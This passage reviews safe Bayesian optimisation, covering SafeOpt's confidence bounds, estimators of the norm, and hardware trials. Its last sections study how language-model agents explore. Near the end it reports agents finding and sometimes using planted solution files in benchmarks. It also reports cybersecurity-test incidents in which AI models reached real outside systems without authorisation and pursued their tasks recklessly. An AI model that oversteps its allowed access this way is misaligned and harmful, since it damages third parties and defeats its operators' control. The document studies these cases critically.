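multiplier = B + (R / √λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, and R limits the strength of the noise. λ is the noise variance used in the model, and δ is the failure probability the designer accepts. K is again the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, and ln det(I + K/λ) is twice the information gained so far.

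Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the model assumes the matching variance of 0.01, and δ is 1%. After one measurement, the term added to B is 3.7, so if the norm is 10, the multiplier is 13.7.

The norm matters because a model's standard deviation doesn't depend on how complex the function is. Without noise, the standard deviation at an input is the largest error the prediction can have there if the function's norm is 1. If the norm is 10, the error can be ten times as large.

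Such a large multiplier can prevent the agent from exploring at all. Suppose the prediction for the seed is 1 above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A multiplier of 2 puts the lower bound 0.8 above the threshold, so the agent can certify nearby options. A multiplier of 13.7 puts it 0.37 below, and the agent can't certify anything. The formula in SafeOpt's original proof gives even wider bounds. Researchers therefore set the multiplier by hand, usually to 2, 3 or 4. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew in 2024, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used such a shortcut.

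### What happens with a multiplier of 2

Their first test checked only the bounds. They generated 100 random functions of one variable with a norm of 10, and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings from each. The model had the correct kernel and length-scale. With a multiplier of 2, the true function went outside the bounds at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

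The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average, about 4,450. The bounds must therefore have failed very often for some functions and rarely for others, so a multiplier that works on one function may fail on the next. According to the paper, though, the readings covered only a quarter of the range on which the researchers checked the bounds. Many of the failures may have been far from any data, where SafeOpt would not yet have taken readings.

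The second test ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions, with a Lipschitz constant about 10% above each function's steepest slope. On average, about one run in 25 included at least one unsafe trial. On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs did.

Fiedler and colleagues then replaced the hand-set multiplier with the formula and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. They ran it with the true norm of 10 and with two wrong values. The table also includes LoSBO, their alternative that doesn't use the norm for safety. Performance is the function's value at the agent's final choice, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

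| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier set to 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm set to 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm set to 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

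With the correct norm, the formula kept every run safe, but almost a third of the runs never started exploring. With a norm of 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was below the 1% the designer had accepted. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and the rate for the worst function was over 13%.

A wrong multiplier on the standard deviation does the most harm at poorly measured options, which an agent with an exploration drive tends to choose. If the multiplier is 2 and should be 12, the lower bound can be too high by ten standard deviations. This error is 0.1 at a well-measured option with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 2 at a poorly measured one with a standard deviation of 0.2.

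### Why nobody knows the norm

The norm depends on how abruptly a function changes compared with the kernel's length-scale. With the bell-shaped kernel from the introduction to Gaussian processes, a function that falls from 0.5 to −0.5 over one length-scale has a norm of at least 1.1. If the same fall takes a tenth of a length-scale, the norm is at least 10. The norm may be higher in both cases because the function may change more abruptly elsewhere.

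Engineers may know how fast a temperature can rise or how sensitive a motor is to its settings. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let engineers use such knowledge to calculate an upper limit on it. Some descriptions require the function's exact values. In others, the norm is a kind of energy that is high for rapidly oscillating functions, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number. Many other kernel methods avoid the problem because they only need the norm to be finite.

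The norm also changes with the kernel. If a designer assumes a length-scale four times too long, a fall over one true length-scale spans only a quarter of the assumed one, and the minimum norm in the example rises from 1.1 to 4.0. Fiedler and colleagues deliberately made this mistake with a different kernel from the one in the example, and Real-β-SafeOpt became unsafe even though they gave it the correct norm for the true length-scale. The paper reports unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, because the average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1%.

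Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that functions are likely to be least smooth where they are unsafe. In their example, a controller multiplies a machine's distance from its target by some factor at every step. Over 100,000 steps, a factor of 0.9999 shrinks a distance of 1 to almost nothing, while a factor of 1.0001 increases it to about 22,000. An agent that has tried only factors below 1 has only seen the distance shrink, and may be unable to tell from its readings how large the norm is.

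### Safety from a slope limit alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, certifies a new option x′ directly from a single reading y at a safe option x:

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest error a reading can have. If the reading is 1.3, E is 0.1, L is 1 per unit and the threshold is 0, every option within 1.2 units is safe. The proof takes one line. The true value at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L per unit on the way to x′. If L and E are right, the guarantee holds with certainty and not merely with high probability.

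In LoSBO, the Gaussian process only helps the agent choose which safe option to measure. A designer can therefore set the multiplier to 2, as Fiedler and colleagues did, or use a wrong length-scale without affecting safety. The researchers suggest that LoSBO performed best because its overconfident model made it explore more boldly.

In these tests, the researchers set E to twice the true noise limit. If E equaled the true limit, a barely safe option could still produce a reading below the threshold, and an operator might shut the machine down unnecessarily.

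A second version, LoS-GP-UCB, searches directly inside the regions certified as safe from the readings, so it doesn't need a grid of options. It performed slightly worse than LoSBO on functions of one variable but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The researchers also ran it on standard test functions with up to ten variables.

LoSBO's zero violations follow from the theorem once L and E are correct, so they are not independent evidence of safety. The researchers calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which no one can do for an unknown machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. L can't be estimated during the run if every trial has to be safe, because the measurements needed for the estimate would have to be safe before L was known.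 If L is too low, LoSBO can fail the way SafeOpt did in the six-option example.

Engineers can at least interpret L and argue about its value, but it isn't always usable. In the unstable controller example, the distance changes by about 22,000 when the factor changes by 0.0002, so a correct L would have to exceed 100 million, and the agent would hardly move from its seed. LoSBO also hasn't been proven to explore everything it safely could. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it sometimes fails to, although they didn't find a case where it did.

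### Estimating the norm from data

An agent could instead estimate the norm as it explores, but finite data alone give only a lower bound, which is the norm of the simplest function that fits the readings. A sharp drop outside the measured region would raise the true norm without changing any of the readings, so every estimator depends on an assumption about the places the agent hasn't measured.

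Tokmak and colleagues assume that the true function resembles random ones. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that pass through the readings, allowing for noise, and calculates the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms as outliers, nearly 80 at most with the paper's settings, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network also estimates the norm, and the algorithm never chooses a random function's norm below that estimate, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the network. An earlier version, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimated the norm but had no proof that the algorithm was safe.

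The *scenario approach* chooses a limit from random samples and has a theorem about how likely the next case is to exceed it. With the paper's settings, there is 99% confidence that B is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. After allowing for noise, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is about 89%, which is low for a machine that can hurt someone. A designer could require a higher probability, but the bounds would be wider.

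In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the norm estimate was too low for two. But those functions were sums of randomly placed kernel bumps, much like the ones the algorithm generates, so the test didn't challenge the main assumption. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption imposes a prior on the unknown function.

The estimate can therefore be too low before any unsafe trial reveals it. It may also stay too low, because the proof lets the estimate fall as data arrive but never rise. (One line of the published pseudocode has this comparison reversed, which would keep the estimate at its starting value of infinity.)

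Tokmak and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on controllers trained for six standard tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged walker. After training, they changed the physics, for example by adding wind. The algorithm tuned between one and eight numbers in each controller and improved all six without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often failed when its guess for the norm was low, sometimes by crashing the lander, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the guess was high.

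Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use a different assumption, namely that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. They fit the simplest possible function to exact values on finer and finer grids. Its norm rises towards the true one, and for such functions a theorem describes how fast the gap closes. If s is the spacing of the grid, the squared norm follows approximately

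c − c′ × s^b.

After c, c′ and b are fitted to the results, setting s to zero gives c, and the square root of c is the estimated norm. A second algorithm adds up the predicted remaining increases to get an upper limit.

The estimates were very accurate. Wenzel and colleagues state that the second algorithm always gave an upper limit where they could calculate the true norm. Their table of results has one exception among 16 cases. For a sine wave, the supposed upper limit is 4.49873, just below the true norm of 4.49880. The shortfall hardly matters in practice, but they call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because the algorithms apply a theorem about infinitely fine grids to finite ones. The algorithms would miss a spike narrow enough to fit between the grid points.

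This method also can't protect an exploring agent, because it needs exact readings from the whole range, including the unsafe part. The researchers used up to 6,561 points for functions of two variables, and the same spacing in five variables would take about 3.5 billion. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate harmlessly, such as the output of a slow controller that an engineer wants to replace with a faster approximation. In one such test, on a simulated chemical reactor, the error bounds held at all 10,000 points the researchers checked.

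### Other kinds of noise, and no norm at all

The formula for the multiplier also assumes that large measurement errors are no more common than under a bell curve. Radar readings and network delays can violate this assumption, and the noise may be stronger at some settings than at others. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) applies the scenario approach to this problem. The algorithm draws random errors from a model of the noise and uses the largest as the limit on the error in the next reading. With the paper's parameters and a single function to learn, this takes 71 draws in the first round and 171 in the 200th.

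In one example with frequent large errors, an agent with the standard bounds made an unsafe trial and an agent with the new bounds didn't. But the researchers set the noise limit in the standard formula to 0.00001, while the noise had a typical size of about 0.1 in the middle of the range, so the example shows the effect of a badly wrong noise limit more than the effect of the noise's shape. The algorithm also tuned two settings of a simulated robot arm over 200 trials without a violation, but there it assumed ordinary bell-curve noise.

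The proof still needs a value for the RKHS norm, which the researchers set to 1. The noise model can also be wrong. If a sensor produces a wild reading once in 1,000 measurements, a record of 200 measurements has an 82% chance of containing none, and a noise model built on such a record would not account for them.

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) drop the norm entirely. Their algorithm generates complete candidate functions that fit the readings and uses the lowest and highest candidate values at each option as the bounds. The candidates can include functions with sudden jumps, which most Gaussian-process methods handle badly. The theorem requires more than 20,000 candidates for a single function over 1,000 options if the bounds may fail 10% of the time.

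The guarantee also requires the true function to be a random draw from the same source as the candidate functions. If the true function has a sudden drop but the designer's source never produces one, the bounds won't allow for it, and only an unsafe trial would reveal the mistake. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on this modelling choice.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes another method, an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that widens the bounds after each unsafe trial and narrows them slightly after each safe one. If the designer accepts unsafe trials 5% of the time, one unsafe trial widens the bounds as much as 19 safe ones narrow them. The algorithm doesn't require anyone to know the norm, but at that rate it would allow about ten unsafe trials in 200, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for a helicopter.

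### Cautious behaviour instead of hard safety

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt and its relatives, as people use them, yield "cautious" behaviour but don't enforce hard safety limits. They accept that these algorithms have worked in many applications, but object that a hand-set multiplier comes with no guarantee and that a designer can't tune it by trial and error where no error is acceptable. In the 2025 paper, they go further, saying that no one can currently ensure in practice that such an algorithm is safe if it relies on a bound on the norm.

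The later estimators weaken this conclusion but don't overturn it. They replace a guess about one obscure number with assumptions about smoothness, noise or typical functions, which a designer may be better able to justify. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026) still describes the rigorous bounds as often conservative and dependent on a known or estimated norm and the right kernel.

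The problem is harder for more general agents. In the camera version of ActSafe, the hand-set weight on the networks' disagreement replaces the confidence multiplier, but the proof provides no formula for setting that weight, even for a designer who knows everything about the environment.

The violation counts are harder to apply to real machines. Fiedler and colleagues compared the algorithms on functions of a single variable, with 20 trials per run and a starting point from which safe exploration was possible. They drew the functions from the family that the model assumes, and even within that family, Real-β-SafeOpt did somewhat better on functions drawn by one method than on the bumpier functions drawn by another. A real machine may be smoother than any of these functions, in which case a multiplier of 2 could be ample, or it may have a sudden instability that none of them has.

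The tests are also limited because the million runs covered only 100 functions. If a method without a proof had been safe on all 100, up to 3% of functions of the same kind could still be dangerous for it, at 95% confidence. A designer has just one machine, which will be the same function in every run.

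## Trials on robots, machines and patients

Real machines are a harder test than artificial functions, because nobody knows their true safety values and an error can break them. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, ran what they describe as the first trial of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. (Bayesian optimisation is the general name for methods that, like GP-UCB and SafeOpt, use a statistical model to choose each new trial.)

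### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

The robot was a small commercial drone with four propellers, and its task was to move one metre to a new position. Its controller worked out how far to tilt the drone from

tilt = k₁ × (position − target) + k₂ × speed,

and the algorithm tuned the two numbers k₁ and k₂, called gains. The manufacturer's own software then turned the desired tilt into propeller commands. The researchers didn't know how that software worked, so they couldn't calculate the best gains in advance.

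Overhead cameras tracked each trial, a five-second flight. Distance from the target, speed, tilt, rotation and large commands all lowered the drone's score. Safety was judged by this score alone. A pair of gains counted as safe if it scored above a threshold, on the grounds that an unstable controller scores badly if the flight is long enough.

The seed was the pair (−0.4, −0.4), which kept the drone stable but made it fly poorly. The researchers wanted the threshold slightly below the seed's score, because an equal threshold would have left no room to certify any neighbours. The formula in the paper puts the threshold slightly above the seed's score, which would classify the seed itself as unsafe, so the formula presumably contains a mistake. They set the confidence multiplier to 2.

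SafeOpt could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, and the researchers deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. An ordinary optimiser would have started with (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain, making the drone unstable on its first flight. SafeOpt instead started with gains very close to the seed, then spread its flights across the growing safe set and finally concentrated on the most promising gains.

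None of the 30 flights fell below the threshold. The final controller reached the target quickly and smoothly, though the paper shows the improvement only in plots of the flight paths and gives no percentage.

This was an important demonstration, but one clean run shows little about how often the method fails. With the same multiplier, about 24 in 25 of Fiedler and colleagues' runs on artificial functions were also clean.

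### A crash that the safety test allowed

In a longer paper on the same drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two settings of a more sophisticated controller. The time constant sets how quickly the controller steers the drone toward its target, and the damping ratio sets how strongly it resists overshooting. The seed values were 0.9 for the time constant and 0.8 for the damping ratio. The score now depended only on the drone's distance from the target during the flight, and they again began by treating a good enough score as proof of safety.

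This time the algorithm classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, and the researchers had to abort the run after a serious crash. A short time constant makes the drone follow its target aggressively, which improves the score but also amplifies measurement noise and can make the drone crash. The score in the earlier trial had included penalties for fast rotation and large commands, so it happened to be a reasonable guide to safety.

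Even a perfect confidence bound on tracking error wouldn't have prevented the crash, because tracking error was the wrong quantity to limit.

The researchers then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second, on how fast the drone could rotate, since rapid rotation is a sign that it is oscillating around its target. This limit was tight, because the manoeuvre is difficult to perform below 0.4 radians per second. With both limits in place, the algorithm stopped expanding before it broke either one. It improved the score mainly by increasing the damping, which made slightly shorter time constants safe.

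In the next trial, the drone followed a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second. It had to keep its average tracking error below 20 centimetres and obey the same rotation limit, and the algorithm tried only settings that met both conditions. The researchers then increased the speed in steps, each time choosing the highest speed for which the model could certify at least one setting from the data so far. They reached 1.8 metres per second, beyond which the drone would have strayed too far from the circle.

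The experiment shows that data from one situation can certify behaviour in a slightly harder one. But the researchers controlled the speed so that the drone always had a certified setting for the conditions it faced. The theorem for changing conditions assumes that such a setting always exists. If none does, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that the algorithm should stop and ask an expert, much like the agents that defer to a mentor.

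A crash revealed that tracking error alone was a poor measure of safety. Small drones are cheap enough to learn from by crashing them, but many other machines are too expensive for that.

### A precision machine, a legged robot and a car's cooling system

In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) tuned the controller of an industrial positioning machine that must be accurate to less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Their version of SafeOpt uses a numerical solver to search the continuous range of settings instead of checking every point on a grid.

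To find an expander, the solver has to search for two points at once, a safe option to measure and an uncertified option that the measurement might show to be safe. If no such pair exists, the problem has no solution, so the researchers replaced the strict requirement with a penalty. The solver can miss the best expander, but that should only slow learning, because checking whether a single chosen option is safe remains easy.

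On the real machine, the new version tracked its target 30% better than an earlier safe-learning algorithm and also beat the manufacturer's automatic tuner. It needed about a seventh as much computation as methods that search a whole grid. These figures measure accuracy and computation, so they don't show whether the new version is safer.

Legged robots are a natural application because a bad gait can make them fall. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), Widmer and colleagues (2023) used safe Bayesian optimisation to tune the gait and feedback controller of a real legged robot. Marco and colleagues (2021) instead had the algorithm learn the robot's limits from failed trials.

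Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, tested an agent that seeks information explicitly. It adjusts one setting of the heat pump that cools an electric vehicle's cabin, namely how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. The best value gives the most cooling per unit of power while keeping the air at the requested temperature. For safety, the pressure after the compressor must stay below a limit.

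The agent starts from a setting known to be safe and tries values half a degree on either side to find the direction in which the pressure rises. After that, it picks the setting whose reward is most uncertain, excluding any that its model predicts to be much worse than the best so far. If its choice lies beyond the range it has already tried, in the direction of rising pressure, it goes only part of the way, and the step gets smaller as the pressure approaches the limit. With the parameters used in the simulation, the step would be about 0.18 °C at 1 bar below the limit, where the agent stops exploring.

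The agent has no confidence bounds on the pressure, so this isn't a safe set in SafeOpt's sense. Staying within the limit depends on the pressure changing steadily in one direction as the setting changes, and on the steps being small enough. A sudden jump in pressure between two settings could take the agent past the limit without warning.

In a simulation, settings above 25 °C were unsafe and the best setting was 24 °C. A cautious agent settled on 23.7 °C after 18 trials without exceeding the limit. An agent that always tried the most uncertain setting needed 22 trials, and one that chose at random needed 25. Both exceeded the limit, but they had no information about it and could choose any value from 3 to 40 °C, so about 40% of their range was unsafe. The cautious agent needed fewer trials partly because it had less to explore.

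Garg and colleagues then tested the agent on a real vehicle in a climate chamber at 35 °C. With a pressure limit of 21 bar, the agent tried eight settings and ended at 15.3 °C. With a limit of 19 bar, it explored less toward the limit and ended at 14.8 °C. The true optimum was 14.4 °C in both cases. The agent never exceeded either limit, and its final reward was within 2% of the best possible.

The trial on the real vehicle was an easier test than the simulation. The paper puts the unsafe region above 21 °C in both cases, far from the optimum, so the agent had little to gain by going near it. If the trial also started at 15 °C, as the simulation did, the agent was closer to the best setting at the start than it was at the end of the first case. An exploration drive is most dangerous when the most informative or rewarding options lie near the safety limit, and only the simulation tested that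 situation.

### How often engineers use safe methods

These trials belong to a much larger literature in which most studies use no safe method. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* covers 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which an algorithm tuned a controller directly on hardware. Only 16 of them used safe exploration, while 57 used ordinary Bayesian optimisation without extensions. The following breakdown comes from matching the review's list of safe studies with its list of applications.

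| Field | Hardware studies | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Industrial and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Vehicles | 5 | 1 |
| Medical and assistive devices | 17 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

(The rows add up to 112 because two studies appear in two fields.)

Safe methods are most common in industry, where a fault can be expensive. The five industrial studies include work on electric motors, positioning systems for making computer chips, and a free-electron laser, which is a light source driven by a particle accelerator. Kirschner and colleagues tuned the laser in 2019. The count is incomplete because the review also describes a study, missing from both lists, that used the Lipschitz-only method LoSBO to tune a car's steering controller.

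Surprisingly, none of the medical studies used safe methods. These studies cover exoskeletons, artificial legs, robots that feed people and electrical stimulation of the nervous system. One study of a robotic knee included constraints, but only the final settings have to satisfy them, so the algorithm may break them while it searches.

One possible reason is that engineers limit such devices to a harmless range before the algorithm starts. Another is that experiments with people need to be short, as the review points out, and an algorithm that has to use results from nearby settings to certify each new setting as safe usually needs extra trials.

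The 2018 paper that introduced StageOpt reports using safe exploration with patients, in clinical experiments on spinal cord stimulation. The review could easily have missed clinical work like this, because it searched leading robotics and control venues systematically but other venues only selectively.

### Violations from wrong model settings

The drone crashed because its designers had limited the wrong quantity. A safe method can also fail on hardware when it limits the right quantity but relies on a wrong statistical model. According to the review, Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) reported safety violations in their work on an autonomous racing car and traced them to wrong settings in their Gaussian process.

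The most important of these settings is usually the length-scale. Suppose the model's prior mean equals the safety threshold, and an exact reading is one prior standard deviation above it. With the bell-shaped kernel and a multiplier of 2, the algorithm then certifies every option within 0.47 length-scales of the measured one as safe. If the designer has set the length-scale to twice its correct value, the algorithm certifies options up to twice as far away as it should.

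Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often corrects such settings as data come in. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided this with the drone because the model determines which data are collected, so settings fitted to those data can be misleading, and the resulting confidence bounds may not contain the true function. A cautious agent is especially prone to this problem because its early readings all come from a small region around the seed. If the function happens to be smooth there, the fitted length-scale will be too long.

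In many safe studies, researchers therefore fix the settings before the first trial and have to guess them. For the drone's first controller, the researchers chose a length-scale of 0.05 for both gains because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 to affect performance greatly. They recommend shorter length-scales and higher noise when in doubt, although this requires more flights. Their choices for the second controller were more cautious than the real drone required, but they could only know this afterwards.

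Choosing these settings in advance is still an open problem. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* says an important next step would be to show how to do it in an application beyond laboratory demonstrators.

### Why these machines were good candidates

The successful trials had several advantages that a more general agent would often lack. One was that they involved very few parameters. The drone's algorithm tuned two numbers and the heat pump's agent tuned one, and the review found that the vast majority of hardware studies tuned fewer than ten. With so few, an engineer can choose a sensible range for each setting and plot the results to see whether the model is plausible. Berkenkamp and colleagues say their method is mostly suited to problems of this size, partly because it is hard to define a suitable Gaussian process for many parameters.

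Each trial also started from a controller that already worked. For the drone, other controllers kept its height, heading and sideways position stable while the algorithm tuned movement in one direction. In the race-car trials of SOOPER and SBSRL, the agents learned whole driving policies instead of a few settings, but they too started from a policy that already drove safely. None of these experiments shows how an agent could find its first safe behaviour in an unfamiliar environment.

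Safety was easy to measure once the researchers had found the right quantity. A pressure sensor or a camera system gave a number after each trial, and engineers knew roughly what value was dangerous. No such sensor exists for many of the harms a general agent could cause. A household robot can measure how hard it grips a cup, but not whether it has thrown away a letter its owner needed.

The results also came quickly, within five seconds for the drone and about five minutes for the heat pump. Such short trials can miss failures that develop slowly. If an oscillation starts at one centimetre and grows by 10% per second, it reaches only 1.6 centimetres by the end of a five-second flight, but about three metres after a minute. A short trial could therefore certify a controller that would crash in normal use.

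Finally, the machines repeated the same task under nearly the same conditions, so what the algorithm learned in one trial still applied in the next. According to the review, Bayesian optimisation is largely limited to such repetitive tasks at present. An agent in a changing world, by contrast, may never face the same choice twice.

Selective reporting could also make the record look better than it is. If a drone crashes during early tests, engineers will adjust the model and fly again, and they may publish only the final series of flights. Suppose ten groups each run one trial of a method that causes a violation in half of all trials, and only the groups with clean trials publish. Readers would see about five successes and no failures. Berkenkamp and colleagues reported their crash, and Wischnewski and colleagues reported their violations, but nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

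Most researchers test a method on a single machine. The review warns that these case studies make it hard to tell whether a method works more generally or has benefited from favourable design choices. It recommends testing on several different problems, repeating each test with different random seeds, and counting violations of any safety limits. This is easy in a simulator, but each extra run on hardware takes time and puts the machine at risk.

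## Observations of language-model agents that explore

A language-model agent usually has none of the advantages that made the drone and the heat pump good candidates for safe exploration. It combines a large language model, which produces text, with a program that carries out some of that text as commands. The program then adds the results to the model's *context*, the text the model reads before it writes more. Such an agent may edit files, send email or use a *shell*, an interface for typed commands, and its options are all the commands anyone could write.

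A bound on information-seeking matters most if these agents seek information in the first place, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

### Sampling or curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that current agents try things out without investigating.

One argument is that a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so the model is a fixed function from its context to the probabilities of the next piece of text. A designer can add randomness, generate many answers and keep the best, or let the model look things up. On this argument, these methods change the function's input or how software samples from its output, but the agent doesn't improve a model of its environment.

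The paper sets five conditions for curiosity:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its observations improve those predictions during the episode.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context in which it arose.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

The first four are enough if someone else supplies the subject. Suppose two agents are studying a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. It isn't curious in the paper's sense. The other is, because it predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, runs the most informative one and applies what it learns to later work.

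Several systems with a reputation for curiosity or exploration fail at least one condition. A training method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration rewards a model for responses to which it assigns low probability, which measures variety in the output and gives no information about the environment. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores and reuses code that worked, but doesn't choose actions for the information they would provide. AlphaEvolve searches for better programs, but people choose the problems and how the programs are scored.

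Amayuelas and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that a model's predictions improve as its context fills up, even though its weights don't change. They accept that this may meet the first two conditions, but reply that the task still determines which actions the agent chooses, and that the improvement disappears once the observations drop out of the context. The second objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that interaction is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient. The third is that reinforcement learning does change the weights. They reply that it usually does so between episodes, so the agent can't revise its predictions in response to what it has just seen.

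The reply about disappearing context matters less for safety than for the definition of curiosity, because an agent can do a lot of damage within a single context.

The paper judges only systems with published designs. If the relevant computation could be hidden inside a network, the paper concludes only that nobody has shown the system to be curious, and it proposes behavioural tests. To test the third condition, researchers would offer an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one.

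Designers can also add a drive to explore when an agent lacks one. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation and chooses actions using a reward for prediction error. Amayuelas and colleagues count WorldLLM as meeting the first four conditions.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often found valuable information and ignored it. The researchers placed the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, for example as a file called solution.sh. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks such as email and calendars, more than 90% of runs displayed a note that a certain command would return the full solution, but agents used the command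 in fewer than 7%.

More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench, where one model's rate of using the solution rose from 11% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37% at the highest. Giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had found. The experiment covered only three families of models. Some models may have left the solution alone because using it looked like cheating. If the agents instead overlooked its importance, they might also overlook an unexpected warning.

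*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) also found that agents explored too little, and that this limited their knowledge of their environments more than failures to retrieve stored information did.

### Rewarding coverage

Agents can explore much more when asked or trained to. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents into three text-based environments (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) without a task and gave them up to 100 steps to find out as much as they could.

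The researchers measured the result with *Exploration Checkpoint Coverage*. For each environment, a program extracts a list of checkpoints from the simulator's internal state. They include places the agent can visit, objects it can handle, and actions that work, such as opening a drawer. The score is

coverage = checkpoints the agent discovered / all checkpoints.

After exploring, each agent wrote a summary of what it had learned. The researchers gave the summary to a second agent, always the small model Qwen3-4B, and measured how much its success rate on ordinary tasks changed.

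| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in the second agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 points |

The small models often stopped early or repeated themselves, and reinforcement learning on tasks alone made them explore even less. One task-trained model looked around a bedroom once and declared it was done. Summaries from poor explorers made the second agent perform slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, found most of what there was to find. Nobody tested it against the five conditions for curiosity, but its behaviour shows that a capable model can explore thoroughly when prompted to.

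Ye and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models, rewarding coverage in one of every six practice runs and task success in the others. With task training alone, Qwen3-4B solved 73.9% of tasks. With the mixture it solved 77.2%, or 79.5% if it could explore before receiving the task. Among failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%, and the rate of recovering from errors rose from zero to 20%. A model trained only on coverage explored but solved 48.7% of tasks.

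The coverage reward is an exploration drive because it rewards discoveries whether or not they help with a task. It acts during training, and the trained model continues to explore afterward. The reward has no term for harm. An action counts as discovered only when the agent has carried it out successfully, so if deleting an account were one of 100 checkpoints, the agent would receive 0.01 for doing it, the same as for opening a drawer.

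The exploration prompt tells the agent to keep track of which actions are reversible, but it also tells the agent to "execute it and observe the actual result" when an action's effect is uncertain. Safe-set exploration requires evidence that an action is safe before the agent tries it. The difference is harmless in a simulated bedroom. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that better explorers could interact with their environments in unexpected ways, and call for permission controls, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions.

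### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Some agents have acted outside the area their operators thought was safe. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs.

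Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these incidents in July. The company then thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation and now says that the models reasoned in a biased way, disregarding or misreading evidence that the systems were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts at concealment. METR, an evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate independently.

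The models went where their tasks led them, so the incidents are evidence about agents that misjudge where it is safe to act, not about curiosity. One model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and at first drew the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

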